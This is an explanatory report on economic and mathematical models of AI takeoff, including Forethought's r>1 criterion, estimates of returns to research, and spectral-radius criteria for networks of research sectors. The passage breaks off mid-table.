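# Whether Complicated Models of AI Takeoff Reduce to Simple Criteria, and What the Reduction Loses

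## What takeoff models contain and what it means to reduce one

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI. Economists and forecasters have built mathematical models of takeoff. Some consist of a single equation, while others include researchers, chips, data, investment and the wider economy. They often sum up the results of even the larger models in one test, such as whether a certain return on research exceeds 1. Such a test, called a takeoff criterion, uses a few quantities to determine whether progress in the model accelerates by itself, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising even if the number of human researchers and chips stays the same.

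Many writers call the underlying feedback "recursive self-improvement". In a note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two researchers explain that they gave up the phrase as a technical term because people use it differently. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, some mean only feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others mean research that runs without humans. The two researchers prefer to ask how strong the feedback is.

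### From Good's claim to Yudkowsky's question

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

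Good's definition implies that each machine can design a better one, but not that the improvements lead to an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110, the successor designs one that scores 115, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. Good's argument assumes away such diminishing returns, and much of the later modelling is an attempt to estimate them.

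Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the claim quantitative by asking how much further cognitive improvement an AI gets from reinvesting its gains. He illustrated the possible answers with k, which in nuclear physics is the average number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce. With k below 1, the process ends in a "fizzle". For example, if an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w), then 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement. Adding those to the original 1,000 and recalculating gives 6.915, and a third round gives the same figure to three decimals. With k just above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy, with AI gradually taking over more of the work. With k far above 1, an AI rewrites its software or acquires hardware fast enough to outpace the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky warned that this single scale combines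 several things that could vary independently, which is still the main worry about takeoff criteria.

### Stocks that feed one another

A takeoff model consists of stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and rules for how each stock affects the growth of the others. The usual stocks are the quality of AI software, the supply of chips, and capital in general (factories, power plants, data centres). Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software again or design better chips. More output pays for more chips. According to the survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, since revised), if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled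 about every ten months for six years.

These loops are held back by bottlenecks, which are inputs or tasks that limit the whole process however abundant everything else becomes. The most familiar bottleneck is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. A mostly automated laboratory also has to wait for humans to do the tasks that only they can do. Testing ideas about AI takes computing power, and a company that gains ten times as many AI researchers doesn't automatically gain ten times as many chips for their experiments. Data may also run short. Trammell and Korinek raise the possibility that even many virtual Einsteins would stall without new information from real economic activity.

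Time is a bottleneck too, since training runs take months. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves, for one model, that any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it rules out infinite growth at a finite date. How much these bottlenecks matter in practice is unsettled. Researchers at METR list data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

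### The law of motion

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in the economy as a whole:

dA/dt = (research effort)^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which in AI models usually means software efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Research effort is an index that combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. Full versions of the equation also include a constant that fixes the units. Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, (research effort)^λ × A^(−β).

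The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes when more of it happens in parallel. Doubling research effort doubles progress at λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 at λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how strongly ideas get harder to find as the level of technology, A, rises. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort can achieve. An earlier version of the survey, Trammell and Korinek (2020), cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that amounts to β = 3.1 for productivity in general. At that value, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate for a given effort by about 88 percent.

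Exponents of this kind are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent, so λ = 0.5 means 1 percent more effort speeds up research by about half a percent.

If effort is constant and β is above zero, the growth rate keeps falling. When AI systems do the research, effort rises with A, which creates feedback. If effort is proportional to A, the equation simplifies to dA/dt = k × A^p, where k is a constant and p = 1 + λ − β (so p exceeds 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β does). Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, classifies growth by the size of this exponent. The table shows three cases, each with A = 1 and a growth rate of 10 percent a year at the start.

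| Year | p = 0.5, sub-exponential | p = 1, exponential | p = 2, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100.00 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | no value: infinite at year 10 |

In the exponential case, the growth rate stays at 10 percent a year. In the sub-exponential case, it falls to 5 percent by year 20. In the hyperbolic case, it reaches 100 percent in year 9, and A becomes infinite at year 10, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; the model must stop describing reality before then. Under other equations, growth can outrun every exponential without reaching a singularity. After two years, the three paths are still within 4 percent of one another, so they would be hard to tell apart in noisy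 data.

Jones considered a different case, in which population growth, set outside the model, makes research effort grow at a steady rate. Technology then settles on a balanced growth path, where every quantity grows at a constant rate. The growth rate of A stays constant when rising effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as effort. That ratio is r, the return to research effort. With r = 1/3, effort that grows by 6 percent a year sustains technological growth of 2 percent a year.

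The balanced growth path lets economists estimate r from historical data with one division. By this method, the work of Bloom and colleagues gives an r of about 1/3 for the economy as a whole. For semiconductors, where the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, Trammell and Korinek get about 5, provided the industry borrowed nothing from research elsewhere. However, the method cannot separate λ from β. A λ of 0.1 with a β of 0.3 gives the same r as a λ of 1 with a β of 3, but if a sudden influx of AI researchers raised research effort a hundredfold, research would immediately speed up by a factor of 1.6 with the first pair and 100 with the second.

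The estimate of r also depends on what counts as research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, rate the one-division method as good for rough estimates. But they ask whether the input in computer chess, for example, is the number of people working on the leading chess engines or the number working on game-playing programs worldwide. In a young field the narrow count can grow far faster, which makes the estimated r smaller. They also report that often no available measure of effort fits the data significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect. A criterion stated to one decimal place may therefore depend on an input that nobody has measured that precisely.

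### When one input runs short

So far this report has treated research effort as a single number, but it combines different inputs, and a great deal depends on how easily one can replace another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the relative price of one input falls by 1 percent, buyers who want the most output for their money raise its relative quantity by σ percent. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero. Trammell and Korinek give food as a less extreme example. Other goods replace it poorly, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce.

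A standard formula for two inputs X and Z, with equal weights, is

output = [½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(XZ), a Cobb-Douglas function. At σ = 0.5 it becomes 2/(1/X + 1/Z). In this example, X is AI researchers, Z is the computing power for their experiments, and both start at 1. If the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold and computing power stays fixed, research effort rises to 10 with σ = 1 and to 1.98 with σ = 0.5. If the number of researchers grows a millionfold instead, the results are 1,000 and just under 2. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits research effort no matter how much the other input grows.

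The limit also depends on the weight of each input. If computing power had a weight of 0.1 in the formula and researchers 0.9, the limit at σ = 0.5 would be 10. So a σ below 1 rules out unlimited gains from one input but leaves room for a large speed-up before reaching the limit. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) separates these factors in a model where AI's effect on research depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks.

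σ is hard to measure from small changes in the inputs. With equal weights and both inputs at 1, adding 1 percent more AI researchers raises research effort by about half a percent whether σ is 1 or 0.5. The two formulas give noticeably different results only when the inputs are far out of proportion, as they would be in a takeoff.

### Three kinds of reduction

Reducing a model means replacing its details with a criterion or a few aggregate terms. The value of the replacement depends on how the modeller arrives at it.

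A reduction is exact if a theorem proves it. Trammell and Korinek describe a simple case, an economy with a fixed population and two stocks, technology and capital. Let α be the elasticity of output with respect to capital, and ξ (xi) the elasticity of technology's growth rate with respect to capital. Better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. Once the rounds have added up, 1 percent more technology brings 1/(1 − α) percent more capital. That capital speeds up research, and growth is hyperbolic if

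ξ/(1 − α) > β

If α and ξ are both 0.5, the left side is 1, far short of a β of 3.1. Raising α to 0.9, as might happen if machines took over most production, brings the left side to 5, which is above β. The inequality determines exactly whether growth explodes, but not when. For example, it leaves out the saving rate, though an economy that saves more builds capital sooner and reaches any explosion earlier. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to many research sectors at once.

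A modeller can rarely prove that a large simulation reduces to a simple criterion, but can run it thousands of times with different inputs and check whether two or three of them account for most of the variation in the results. If they do, the reduction is statistical. Its weakness is that it depends on the ranges from which the modeller drew the inputs. An assumption that hardly varied between runs will look unimportant, even if correcting it would greatly change the results.

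The remaining kind is local, meaning that it holds only near present conditions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example for several competing laboratories. It uses a grid of numbers showing how much a small gain in research capability at one laboratory adds to later gains there and at its rivals. Whether small gains die out or build up depends on the grid's spectral radius, roughly the factor by which a gain multiplies on each round through the whole network. Suppose each of two laboratories turns a gain of 1 into a further gain of 0.7 for itself and 0.4 for the other. Neither could keep the process going alone, but together they multiply every shared gain by 1.1 each round. These numbers describe responses to small changes, and they may be quite different after a hundredfold rise in AI labour, just as σ = 1 and σ = 0.5 look alike at the start but differ later.

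### Whether, when, how fast and how far

A criterion normally concerns whether progress accelerates by itself. People who worry about takeoff or look forward to it also want to know when it would happen, how fast it would be and how far AI would advance.

The hyperbolic case in the table, which reaches its singularity in year 10, shows that the first two are only loosely related. If the exponent p is lowered from 2 to 1.1 and initial growth stays at 10 percent, the model still passes the test because p exceeds 1, but the singularity moves to year 100. After ten years, A is then 2.87, compared with 2.72 for a plain exponential, a difference few people would notice.

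The nuclear pile from which Yudkowsky took his k illustrates how the test k > 1 leaves out speed, though he was careful not to offer the pile as an argument about AI. The first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled only every two minutes, because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came from fission products that took time to break down. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Both piles pass the test, so an engineer who knew only that k was above 1 would not know whether there was time to push the control rod back in.

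How far a takeoff goes depends on limits that the law of motion leaves out. Ord points out that diminishing returns of the β kind slow progress but never stop it, because a power law has no upper bound. Real AI systems may be limited by the best performance that silicon chips or neural networks allow, or by a lack of training data for some skills. Modellers can add a term for such a ceiling that is negligible at first and dominates later. Two models with the same λ and β could then match at every early data point, but differ on whether AI research ends up three times as productive as today or a million times.

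## Forethought's software model and the return to research effort

The best-known takeoff criterion is that r, the return to research effort, must exceed 1. Later papers often take it from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. There would be a software intelligence explosion if better software alone could then keep progress accelerating.

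Forethought's toy example measures progress in research papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. These times add up to eight months, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite at that point. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes two months.

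### From the law of motion to r > 1

Jones's law of motion turns the example into a general condition. For a research effort E, it gives A a growth rate of E^λ × A^(−β), leaving out the constant that fixes the units. When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this for E gives

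growth rate of A = (kA)^λ × A^(−β) = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The λ in the exponent comes from the extra researchers that better software supplies, and the β from ideas getting harder to find. The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β > 1

For any r, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The researchers in the toy example never duplicate one another's work, so λ is 1, and β depends on how much the number of papers grows with each doubling. If the number triples, then 2^β = 3, so β is 1.58 and r is 0.63. If it grows by half, β is 0.58 and r is 1.71.

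If r were exactly 1, growth would stay exponential. Eth and Davidson think this is unlikely, but they suggest that people might keep progress close to exponential by limiting AI research whenever it sped up too much and relaxing the limits later, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the pandemic.

### What the derivation assumes

The algebra is exact, so the disputes are about its premises. One premise is that AI research is fully automated. If people still had to do some of the tasks, ten times as many AI researchers would not produce ten times the research effort, and E would no longer be proportional to A.

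*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that, even with full automation, whether E = kA holds depends on what A measures. If A measures how efficiently a trained AI system runs, the equation holds by arithmetic, because halving the computing power each AI researcher needs lets the same hardware run twice as many. But most data on software progress concern the efficiency of training. More efficient training produces more capable AI researchers, so E = kA then requires the assumption that their effective number rises in proportion to training efficiency. The paper calls this assumption potentially questionable.

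The equation assumes that enough weak researchers can match one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli so replaces r with separate returns for capability and efficiency. The error may make the model understate the case for an explosion, because a gain in ability is worth more than the model allows if no crowd of mediocre researchers can match a genius.

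Davidson answers this objection by comparing researchers only in small steps. The method is to estimate how many average researchers do as much as one who is slightly better than average, convert that gain in ability into extra copies, and repeat for the next small gain. The "copies" in the model are then mostly a unit of ability. This preserves E = kA by defining a doubling of software as anything that helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. But the difficulty moves to measuring A, since someone has to decide how many such doublings past progress contains.

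The formula also holds λ and β constant however far software advances. There is a limit to what a given stock of chips can do, and at that limit r must be zero. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to place the limit just above the first systems that can replace human researchers, but no one knows how soon r would fall.

The remaining premise is that nothing else holds research back. One objection is that training runs take months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each improvement to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain in training efficiency could cut the next run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. There may also be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. In a 2026 report for Epoch AI's *AI software progress* pages, Trammell argues that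 the progress of even millions of virtual researchers may depend on how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. The law of motion has no such limit, so in the model a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

### Reading r off historical growth rates

On a balanced growth path, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, supply the numbers for one such division. They write for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and use data on OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In continuous annual rates, the company's staff grew at 0.85 (about 2.3-fold a year), its spending on computing power at 1.3 (3.7-fold), and the efficiency of training language models at 1.1 (threefold). Computing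 power took roughly two thirds of the research budget, so it gets a weight of two thirds:

growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r ≈ 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

If only staff counted as research effort, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. When computing power is also counted as an input, the same data give an r below 1.

If research effort includes computing power as well as labour, only the labour part grows in a software intelligence explosion, because the number of chips stays fixed. If research effort is also a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of one third on labour, the r that decides whether progress accelerates is a third of the r estimated from historical data. Ho and Whitfill report that this correction puts all their estimates below 1. Whether computing power for experiments limits research that much is disputed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence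 Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports opposite answers from two versions of its model.

Ho and Whitfill also estimate r for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, adjusts an earlier Epoch AI estimate for computer vision. The table lists these figures, with Ho and Whitfill's estimates not yet corrected for fixed chips.

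| Source | Data | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, counts of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, counts of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning, counts of papers | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96, from the division above | none given |
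| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, with adjustments | none given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed chips |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The ranges are of different kinds. Tadepalli calculated the chess range as a 95 percent interval from a published standard error. The ranges for the three fields of AI are 90 percent credible intervals, and the Forethought ranges are their authors' judgements. The rows are also not independent, because both Forethought papers rely heavily on Epoch AI's work. The seven rows mostly lean towards an r above 1, but they are therefore weaker evidence than seven separate studies would be.

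Chess has the best output data. The open-source engine Stockfish received frequent updates between 2013 and 2024, and its playing strength shows how much less computing power each new version needed to match an old one. For the three fields of AI, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate and had to assume steady progress. The estimate for chess is also below 1, although a chess engine is a poor stand-in for a language model.

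Flaws in the measures of research effort can push r in either direction. A count of papers on language models may be too narrow and make r too small, because it leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Chan and colleagues note that software improved during years when computing power was growing fast. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains at large scales than at small ones. An estimate that credits researchers with all of that progress makes r too high for a world where computing power stays fixed.

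Eth and Davidson also cite estimates from outside image recognition. Epoch AI's central estimates there range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle, with 1.1 for programs that solve linear optimisation problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers, which gives 4, but they advise readers to treat that result with particular caution. Their best guess of 1 to 4 also allows for improvements that don't show up in the data on training. They lower it to 0.5 to 2 for when computing power stops growing, which is the relevant case for a software intelligence explosion.

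Davidson and Houlden show each step of their adjustment.

| Step | Median r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other work after training adds further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to find new ideas for | 1.7 |
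| The easier ideas run out between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimate ends close to where it began only because large adjustments cancel out. It would end at about 0.6 if better training did not double the value of software in the second row, and at about 2.1 if the fifth row's correction for larger machines were unnecessary. Each adjustment moves r by more than the final estimate's distance from 1, and each rests on rough evidence. For the second row, small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden choose 2. They put the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at about 60 percent, which seems a fair reading of such evidence.

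### The same r at different speeds

Even if we knew r, we would not know how quickly growth accelerates. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises tenfold after log₂(10)/(λ − β) doublings of A. This number depends on the difference between λ and β, which can vary widely for the same r because r is their ratio. For example, r is 1.2 both when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 and when λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, but the tenfold increase takes about 33 doublings in the first case and 66 in the second.

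Chan and colleagues calculate how long such an acceleration might take. They average the central estimates for Ho and Whitfill's three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, reaching that speed takes about 17 months.

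The next table applies their method, with the same first doubling, to other values of λ and β.

| λ | β | r | Doublings of A until progress is ten times as fast | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 20 | about 3 years |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 1.39 | 40 | about 6 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 33 | about 5 years |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 66 | about 10 years |

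The top three rows have the same r, but the time differs by a factor of four. Chan and colleagues get the shortest time because their λ is above 1. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of the effect that duplicated work would have. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They explain that λ and β cannot be estimated separately from the data, and hope that the ratio is still about right. Even if it is, calculating the pace requires the separate values, so the 17-month figure depends on the least reliable part of the estimates.

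An r below 1 does not guarantee slow progress either. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7, the first doubling after full automation takes one month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They say this is very roughly comparable to the yearly progress that leading AI systems currently make from software and hardware together.

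### How large an explosion might be

In the last row of the table, A has to grow by a factor of about 10²⁰ before progress is ten times as fast, and r is unlikely to stay constant over that much growth. Davidson and Houlden therefore let r fall. They also add two quantities that the criterion leaves out: how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, and how far software is below its ceiling, the best that the chips allow. Each time software doubles in their simulation, r falls by a fixed amount, and the new r determines how long the next doubling takes. They choose the amount so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

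The initial speed-up depends on what counts as full automation. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace every human researcher at an AI company. This gives the company 900 times the labour, with the same computing power for experiments. Under their median assumptions, λ is 0.6 and labour has a weight of 0.5 in research effort, so the number of researchers has an exponent of only 0.3. Thirty times as many researchers therefore make progress 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast. They assume that faster thinking avoids duplication, so λ doesn't apply to it, and it multiplies the rate of progress by a further 30^0.5 = 5.5. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast.

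Surveys gave similar figures. Five AI researchers estimated that such a system would speed up AI progress by 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so they take this to mean a tenfold speed-up of software. The same researchers' estimates of the separate sources of the gain implied a 28-fold speed-up. The simulation uses a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may have made the easiest improvements by then.

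The distance to the ceiling is more speculative. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸ calculations, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human brain over a lifetime of learning. This suggests that AI training could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning, and they allow for two to six. They add another four to ten for ways to do better than the brain, such as more and better data, learning rules that biology cannot implement, and copies that directly share what they have learned. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

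Davidson and Houlden draw these quantities at random from their ranges, along with r and the exponent on the number of researchers, and run the model many times. They find about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress at least ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months are about 40 and 10 percent. A year of progress here means the recent annual progress from software and hardware combined. Since software accounts for only half of that, three such years require six years' worth of software progress.

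The first of these results, three years of progress in one, depends mostly on the initial speed-up and less on the criterion r > 1. The value of r mainly has to be high enough that progress doesn't slow down too soon. With every input at its median, r starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Up to that point, the feedback raises the pace by at most about a third above the initial eightfold jump. The jump alone, if it lasted a year, would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress. For ten years of progress in one, r must stay high for a long time and the ceiling must be far away.

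Chan and colleagues also reach a tenfold pace, but their calculation has no initial jump, so all of the acceleration comes from r being above 1. Someone who doubts their value for λ could still accept Davidson and Houlden's three years, while someone who thinks 900 times the labour would achieve little without more chips might reject both results.

Davidson and Houlden also test two changes to the model. Adding the time needed to retrain each new system hardly affects the results. When AI instead speeds up research gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of AI progress in one year rises from about 18 to 32 percent, but that version also starts with a median r of 1.7 and a more distant ceiling. Davidson later explained that with unchanged inputs, the gradual version gives a slower takeoff.

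### Whether the procedure exceeds its evidence

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. But in an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the model had far more detail than the knowledge behind it could support. For example, the paper estimates that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could make learning 3 to 30 times as efficient. The reader asked why the upper figure was not 300, or three million, since no known physical limit rules these out. Much of the evidence on the initial speed-up consisted of five people's guesses. The reader feared that many people would see equations and thousands of simulated outcomes and assume they were based on solid measurements.

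Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. He argued that without a simulation he would understand less well what his own guesses imply, and others could not replace them with theirs. He agreed that readers might overestimate the strength of the evidence, and removed the word "exactly" from a description that said the paper showed how big an explosion would be. He also accepted that the true uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the range in the simulation.

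In the discussion, another reader noticed that the upper estimates for improving on human learning added up to 14 factors of ten, but the paper had put the total at 12 and then cut it to 10. Davidson tested how much this total matters by rerunning the model with 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points.

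The objection about the ceiling is therefore strongest against the forecasts of extreme outcomes. The three-year forecast is more vulnerable to the reader's other objection, that the initial speed-up is based on guesses. In the model, doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion twice as fast, and the five researchers' answers differed by a factor of ten. The researchers could not draw on experience, because no laboratory has yet had 900 times the labour on the same chips.

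## The innovation-network model, in which many feedback loops become one sum

Forethought's criterion, r > 1, covers only the software loop, which may be slightly too weak to keep progress accelerating on its own. But AI researchers could also design better chips, and AI workers elsewhere could raise the economic output that pays for them. Tom Davidson, Thomas Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek calculate how much these other loops contribute. Davidson and Houlden also built Forethought's simulation of a software explosion. Halperin and Korinek are economists, and Korinek has since joined the Anthropic Institute. The four treat the economy as a network of research sectors in which progress in one can speed up research in the others, and their criterion is an exact reduction of this model.

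### Software and hardware together

Let S be the efficiency of AI software and H the computing power that a dollar buys. In a version with only these two sectors, and without the constants that fix the units,

growth rate of S = H^h × S^(−β_S)

growth rate of H = S^s × H^(−β_H)

The exponents h and s measure spillovers. If hardware improves by 1 percent, software research speeds up by h percent, and if software improves by 1 percent, hardware research speeds up by s percent. The two betas measure how strongly ideas get harder to find in each sector, after subtracting any help that a technology gives to its own research. If either technology stood still, progress in the other would slow down. Together they explode if

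h × s > β_S × β_H

Suppose that h is 0.5, s is 0.6, β_S is 1 and β_H is 0.2. A 1 percent gain in software speeds up hardware research by 0.6 percent. Because hardware ideas get harder to find only slowly, hardware ends up 0.6/0.2 = 3 percent better in the long run than it would have been. That speeds up software research by 1.5 percent and, since β_S is 1, makes software 1.5 percent better. The next trip around the loop produces a gain of 2.25 percent. If β_H were 0.4, the first trip would produce a gain of only 0.75 percent, and the gains would die out. Software can therefore have poor returns and still take part in an explosion if the returns in hardware are good enough.

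A note by Jones (2026), *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives a short proof for a similar pair of equations, but with capital and ideas as the two stocks. Jones and two co-authors published the condition in 2019, but their proof contained an error, which Philip Trammell found and corrected. In December 2025 Jones asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for a cleaner argument, and the note reproduces its answer.

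The argument replaces each stock by a power of itself, chosen so that the stock's own diminishing returns disappear from its equation. For software and hardware, the replacements are x = S^(β_S) and y = H^(β_H). The speed at which x rises then depends only on y, with an exponent m = h/β_H, and the speed at which y rises depends only on x, with an exponent n = s/β_S. Eliminating y shows that x eventually rises at least as fast as a constant times x^η, where

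η = m(n + 1)/(m + 1)

This exponent exceeds 1 exactly when m × n does, which is the same condition on spillovers and diminishing returns. In the example, m is 2.5 and n is 0.6, so η is 1.14 and growth is hyperbolic.

In the capital version, some machines also wear out every year. Jones argues that this does not change the test, because wear grows in proportion to the stock of machines, while feedback above the threshold grows faster and eventually outweighs it. An economy whose chips last three years passes or fails the test at the same exponents as one whose chips last ten, but it takes longer to reach any explosion.

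### The largest eigenvalue

With more than two sectors, a gain can spread between sectors by many routes, and comparing two products no longer covers them all. Davidson and colleagues use a feedback matrix, a table with one row and one column for each sector. Each entry is the percentage by which the row's technology ends up higher when the column's rises by 1 percent. In the example, the entry from hardware to software is 0.5 and the entry from software to hardware is 3.

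Multiplying the matrix by a list of gains gives the next round's gains. For some mix of gains, each round multiplies every gain by the same factor. The largest such factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, or spectral radius, and growth explodes if it is above 1. In the example, gains of 1 percent in software and 2.45 percent in hardware become 1.22 percent and 3 percent, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.22. A full trip from software to hardware and back takes two rounds, so it multiplies gains by 1.22 squared, which is the factor of 1.5 found above.

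Epidemiologists use the same calculation for diseases with several kinds of host. In *The Basic Reproduction Number*, each entry of the matrix is the number of new infections of one type that one infected individual of another type is expected to cause. The largest eigenvalue is R₀, which Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, loosely describes as the number of people an infectious person is expected to infect. If a sick person infects three mosquitoes and each mosquito infects half a person on average, the disease spreads even though mosquitoes never infect one another.

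In the earlier example of two competing laboratories, neither could keep the process going alone. With more sectors, even two together may be unable to. For example, if a 1 percent gain in any one of three sectors brings a further 0.4 percent to itself and to each of the others, the largest eigenvalue is 0.4 for one sector alone, 0.8 for any pair and 1.2 for all three.

### The loop through output and investment

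Better technology also makes the economy richer, which allows more spending on research. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, connects this loop with economic history. Growth in world output has sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years, but output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the past 150 years. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. During the demographic transition, families had fewer children as countries grew richer, so extra output stopped producing extra people.

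AI could restore the missing link, because output can buy chips and chips can run AI workers. In the innovation-network model, the amount of AI labour is the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar and the money invested in chips, so a 1 percent rise in any of the three means 1 percent more AI labour. AI labour works in four sectors: the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and research for the rest of the economy (A). The table shows the effect of 1 percent more AI labour in each sector, where f is the share of the sector's labour tasks that AI performs and r is the return to research effort in that sector.

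| Where AI labour works | What it improves | Further rise in AI labour, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | Output, which pays for more chips | f_Y |
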